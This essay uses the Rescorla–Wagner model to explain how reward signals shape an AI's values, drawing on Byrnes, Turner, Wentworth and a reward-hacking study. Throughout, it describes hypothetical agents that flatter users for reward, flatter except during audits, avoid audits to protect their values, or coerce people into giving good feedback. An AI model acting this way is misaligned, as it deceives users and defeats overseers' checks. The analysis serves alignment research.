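An assistant that earns a reward whenever a detector registers a pleased user may come to value smiles, help or a mixture of the two. Flattering someone activates only the concept "the user looks pleased", while fixing a fault that nobody notices activates only "the user was helped". The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts how each of these cases would change the assistant's values, and therefore whether later experience would correct credit first given to the wrong concept.

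### Correction follows the reward

The agent that began by earning rewards for help alone ended with a value of 0.68 on "helped" and 0.32 on "pleased". If it then fixes an unnoticed fault, the detector registers nothing, no reward comes, and "helped" loses a tenth of its value. In the next few ordinary conversations, both concepts are active and the reward is slightly larger than the agent predicts, so both gain value. Three quarters of the gain goes to "pleased" because it has a higher learning rate. Overall, 7.5% of the value of "helped" has moved to "pleased".

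Flattery has exactly the same effect in a different way. The smile brings more reward than "pleased" alone predicts, so "pleased" gains value. The two concepts together then predict too much reward, so both lose a little value in later conversations. After four exceptions of either kind, this agent prefers flattery to the repair.

If the designers replace the detector with a careful audit that rewards only help, flattery earns nothing and unnoticed repairs earn the full reward, so value moves toward "helped" instead. The table shows the value of "helped" in each case, assuming enough ordinary conversations between exceptions for the two values to add up to 1 again.

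| Early training | At the start | Detector rewards smiles: after 10 exceptions | After 30 | Audit rewards help: after 10 exceptions | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help alone | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| None | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Smiles alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The effect of early training fades in both cases, but the learning rule moves value towards whatever predicts reward in the exceptions, whether or not the designers meant to reward it. When the reward comes from a smile detector, the agent that started out valuing help loses that good value. The agent that started out valuing smiles keeps valuing them, because it already predicts the reward correctly.

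The process would continue past smiles. If a poster of a smiling face set off the detector and the agent noticed, some value would move from "the user looks pleased" to "the detector registers a pleased user". In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares this pressure to that of a river flowing toward the sea. For instance, if human feedback is part of the reward function, an AGI could eventually learn to kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback.

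The agent's choices also affect how often exceptions happen. An agent that values help will make unnoticed repairs, and each unrewarded repair weakens the preference that led to it. An agent that values smiles will flatter people. Flattery strengthens that agent's preference under the smile detector and quickly weakens it under the audit.

### Could designers stop the updates?

If further learning fits the agent to flaws in the reward function, designers could try to stop that learning. Byrnes points out that a brain-like AGI would have to keep learning facts to do anything useful, but designers might switch off or limit updates to its desires once it wanted roughly the right things.

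Byrnes calls too much updating *over-sculpting* and too little *under-sculpting*. Under-sculpting leaves the agent with whatever values it had when the updates stopped, which may depend on the order of its training. Freezing the help-first agent immediately would preserve its 0.68 on "helped", but also its 0.32 on smiles. He considers this dependence on history a minor problem, because designers could still make some guesses about the result.

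Byrnes is more worried about *concept extrapolation*, or how a concept applies to situations unlike any the agent has met. "The user was helped" combines the ideas that the user got what they asked for, felt better afterwards and was better off a year later. If these usually went together in training, the learning rule would have settled their total value but not each one's share, just as the shares of two cues that always appear together depend on their history. The shares matter when the agent meets a situation where some of these ideas hold and others don't. Byrnes's example is whether it would be helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith.

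A person facing an unfamiliar case can think it over and notice how they feel about it. Their innate social reactions supply new reward, so their values keep developing. An agent with frozen values can't do this. Byrnes suspects that people underestimate the problem because of how they use words like "flourishing". When they ask whether a strange future counts as human flourishing, they are partly asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept seems to extend well to unfamiliar cases.

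One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they picked up in training. Byrnes had anticipated this in a footnote, where he argues that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so cases that sound strange may still be familiar to a language model. He expects failures of extrapolation to be blatant, but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

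Designers could also avoid the competition for credit by installing a value directly. In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023), Byrnes suggested finding the activity in an AGI that represents "human flourishing", giving it a very high value and setting the value of everything else to zero. As a simple model, he assumed that the value of a thought is a weighted combination of the values of its parts, much as the Rescorla–Wagner model adds up the associative strengths of cues. Designers might find the activity by showing the AGI videos in which someone says "human flourishing", but they could instead find the activity that represents a person saying those words.

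Even if the right concept were chosen, the agent would soon value other things too. It would probably need to place some value on useful habits, such as keeping a to-do list, and its code would not distinguish means from ends. Byrnes hoped that flourishing would stay much more valuable than the habits that served it. He had no proposal for controlling what happened if the concept itself broke apart as the agent learned more, and he has since become more pessimistic about the plan.

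### What Byrnes changed in 2026

A more selective approach would stop updates only in some situations. In his 2025 essay, Byrnes suggests that human compassion works this way. He imagines a supernatural being who offers him a small favour for his spouse in exchange for destroying a distant planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. He proposes that people learn what compassion responds to when other people are physically present, and that this learning pauses when they are absent, so people don't learn to stop caring about anyone out of sight.

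In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says that he had tied pausing updates too closely to being kind, and that pausing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. He refuses to harm the aliens because his reward function responds to his *belief* about whether they are happy. In the assistant example, this is closer to replacing the smile detector than to freezing the agent's values at a good moment.

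The 2026 essay also makes freezing at a good moment look harder. Suppose an AGI wants the approval of someone called Hugh. Hugh may approve of honest answers and of dishonest ones that fool him, and he expresses approval in both cases. Byrnes therefore thinks "coming across as honest" would be easier to learn than honesty, the same problem he saw with "don't get caught being misleading".

His alternative starts from a different innate reward. An AGI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in being honest and clear with others, as he thinks happened to him. He is unsure how this works in people and expects the plan to fail, though he likes it better than the other plans he knows.

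Byrnes says that when he used to consider whether the AGI should stop updating at all, he kept rejecting each option because of its drawbacks. He now leans towards continued updating, since people's values also keep changing, and hopes that the AGI would use foresight to protect the values that mattered most. He would have it begin by studying the situation and discussing it with people. This would postpone changes from new technology, but perhaps not those from thinking hard about philosophy.

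### Experiences the agent never has

The learning rule can correct a value only through experiences the agent has. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, and an AGI that understood its own learning could do the same. It might also take more direct measures, such as changing its own learning rates.

Byrnes expects agents that care about the distant future to protect their desires by default. A man who has spent years campaigning to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. But Byrnes doesn't regard this self-protection as inevitable, because people also welcome some changes in what they want and often think they have become wiser with age.

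Whether designers should welcome an agent's avoidance of experiences that could change its values depends on what the agent wants at the time. An agent that preferred smiles could avoid an audit, and one that preferred help could refuse to flatter anyone. The second agent's preference for help would still weaken as its repairs went unrewarded. It could prevent this by no longer making repairs, which would defeat the purpose, or by telling users about each repair so that they smiled.

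A value can also survive experiences that should correct it. The writer Scott Alexander uses the term *trapped prior* for an expectation so strong that contrary evidence doesn't change it. Byrnes suggests one way this could happen. In his theory, some learned predictors can trigger the reaction they predict. If the thought of a spider causes alarm, the alarm seems to confirm the prediction, even though the spider did nothing.

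If a predictor's teaching signal is nine tenths its own prediction and one tenth the actual outcome, the error is only a tenth of what it should be. With a learning rate of 0.3, ten encounters with harmless spiders would normally reduce a fear of 1 to 0.03, but here they leave it at 0.74. If the signal were entirely the prediction, the fear would never change. An AGI with such predictors could keep a mistaken aversion for the same reason, although its designers could decide how much a predictor influences its own teaching signal.

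### Turner's diamonds

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner is more hopeful that a good early value would last. In 2022, he described how simple training might produce an AI that cares about diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid having to define human values, and he presented the proposal as a plausible story with many invented details.

Turner's AI first learns about the world from a large body of data and from imitating people, some of whom are looking for diamonds. It therefore has a concept of diamonds before it receives any reward. The designers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. They might put a label under each diamond to activate the concept more strongly. Finally, the AI practises harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, and finds a diamond and a reward at the end of each one.

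The plan closely resembles a blocking experiment. The early training makes "diamond" a good predictor of reward, and the later tasks add new concepts alongside it. Turner expects the diamond concept to leave little gradient for competing concepts, as a feature that already fits the labels does in an image classifier. His AI learns by policy gradients, which make rewarded actions more likely and shrink as the AI becomes almost certain to take them. Turner argues that by the time the AI understands its own training, it will want to keep caring about diamonds and will avoid updates that would change this.

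John Wentworth objected that people make mistakes when they give rewards. A concept that matches their labels, mistakes included, will sometimes earn reward when "diamond" does not, so it should gain strength relative to "diamond". Turner replied that the AI would already know about diamonds but nothing about how its trainers assigned labels. He expected a few mistakes to do little harm and the strength of the diamond value to decline smoothly as mistakes became more common. Wentworth answered that the AI wouldn't need to understand the whole labelling process, because people's mistakes follow simple patterns.

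The Rescorla–Wagner rule partly supports both of them. Suppose "diamond" starts with a value of 1, "looks like a diamond" starts with 0, and both have a learning rate of 0.1. If the trainers catch nine out of ten glass fakes and withhold the reward for those, "diamond" declines smoothly, as Turner expected, and settles at 0.9, while "looks like a diamond" settles at 0.1. If they miss every fake, "looks like a diamond" overtakes "diamond" after 14 fakes and eventually ends up with all the value.

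The same thing happens when mistakes are rare if some concept matches the labels exactly. Perhaps every real diamond sparkles, and so does every fake that fools the trainers, but no other fake does. "Sparkles" would then predict reward perfectly, and 14 mistakes would again be enough for it to overtake "diamond". If mistakes were half as common, the early lead would last twice as long. Turner's plan therefore depends on the AI learning to protect its values before it has seen too many mistakes. Wentworth thought this was an advanced skill that the AI would learn only after it had learned the pattern of mistakes. Turner thought the early lead might be enough even without that skill.

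They also disagreed about how accurate the final values need to be. Wentworth argued that if all of the AI's values are imperfect proxies, they may well fail in the same situations. Turner, who wanted an AI that strongly valued diamonds among other things, disagreed, and later argued that having more values improves the chance that some are good.

Correct labels might not be enough either. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, used a prompt that encouraged a language model to cheat on programming problems by writing code that merely passed a faulty test. They kept only the 146 honest solutions and trained models on them without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more after this training. GPT-4.1, which had cheated often before, cheated less, but every model they tested cheated more after this training than after standard training.

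The final answers were honest, but half of the written reasoning mentioned a test and about a third stated an intention to pass it. In a comment on *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Turner concluded that training had strengthened this reasoning along with the answers. If so, rewarding the assistant only for genuine help could still strengthen the thought of pleasing the user when that thought had led to the help. Training models on the answers alone would test this explanation more directly, but the researchers had not yet done so.

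Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a different objection to the diamond plan. He argued that an AI that learns to solve hard problems will also acquire goals such as understanding the world or using its memory well, and that when it later resolves conflicts among its goals, it may not favor the one that is strongest at the time. Turner agreed that the AI would have other goals, but expected it to keep the diamond value too. If that value were strong when the AI resolved its conflicts, it would push the AI away from any resolution that produced no diamonds. Turner still considered the objection a real concern.

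Blocking does little to prevent the kind of goals Soares has in mind. In temporal-difference learning, clear thinking gains value because it comes before the diamond and leads to it. Byrnes's to-do list would gain value in the same way. Such goals should normally remain weaker than the diamond value, but we can't predict from the learning rule what an AI would decide on reflection.

### Would the old value disappear?

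In the table at the start of this section, any value a concept loses is erased. The Rescorla–Wagner model likewise treats extinction as unlearning. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers widely accept that this is wrong, because extinguished responses can return in several ways.

Extinguished fear can return with the passage of time alone (*spontaneous recovery*). *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Quirk in which rats learned to fear a cue and then underwent extinction. Different groups were tested after different delays, up to 14 days, and those tested later showed more fear. Fear can also return after a reminder, such as a mild shock without the cue (*reinstatement*), or when the animal meets the cue in a different place from where extinction happened (*renewal*).

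*From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* explains that renewal happens in places the animal has never been, as well as in the place where it first learned the fear. In new places, the original memory tends to determine how the animal responds. The usual explanation is that extinction adds a second memory, that the cue is now safe, and that this memory depends more on the animal's surroundings than the first one does.

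Suppose the old value of a smile remains at 1 and an audit adds an opposing value of −0.9. The total would be 0.1, so the agent would seem to have almost lost interest in smiles. If the opposing value then faded by half, the total would rise to 0.55 without any new reward for smiling.

Something similar can happen even under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, if the agent can tell when it is being audited. Suppose the agent that started with smiles flatters people during audits and gets no reward. If the signs of an audit are as noticeable as the smile, the two share the negative error equally, so the smile's value falls to about 0.5 and the value of the audit signs falls to about −0.5. The agent then expects no reward from flattery during audits, but still expects about half the original reward at other times. Kamin's rats likewise recovered some fear of the noise when he removed the light that had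 signalled safety. Designers could reduce this effect by auditing in many different settings with no recognisable feature in common.

Extinction may sometimes change the original memory. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* says that most research supports the view that extinction is new learning, but some data suggest erasure. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* contrasts extinction, which needs long exposure to the cue, with *reconsolidation*, in which a brief reminder opens the old memory to change. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice spent five minutes in an open arena two hours before a session that combined a reminder with extinction. Their month-old fear did not return after another month, in a different place or after a reminder shock.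 The groups in the delay test had only nine or ten mice each, and a lasting absence of fear does not prove that the memory is gone.

An AGI might not share this feature of animal memory. A value function with one adjustable number per concept would have no hidden trace of an old value to recover, and Qiao's DeltaNet models, which use a rule of this kind, showed no spontaneous recovery. But a larger network that also represents its surroundings could learn that smiles don't predict reward in certain places, just as language models can learn context-specific behavior after inoculation prompting.

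If old values returned as extinguished fears do, the order of training would matter more than it appears to in the table. An agent that valued smiles first could behave well throughout its later training and then go back to flattery in an unfamiliar setting. Similarly, one that valued help first might go back to helping, even after a long period in which only smiles earned reward.
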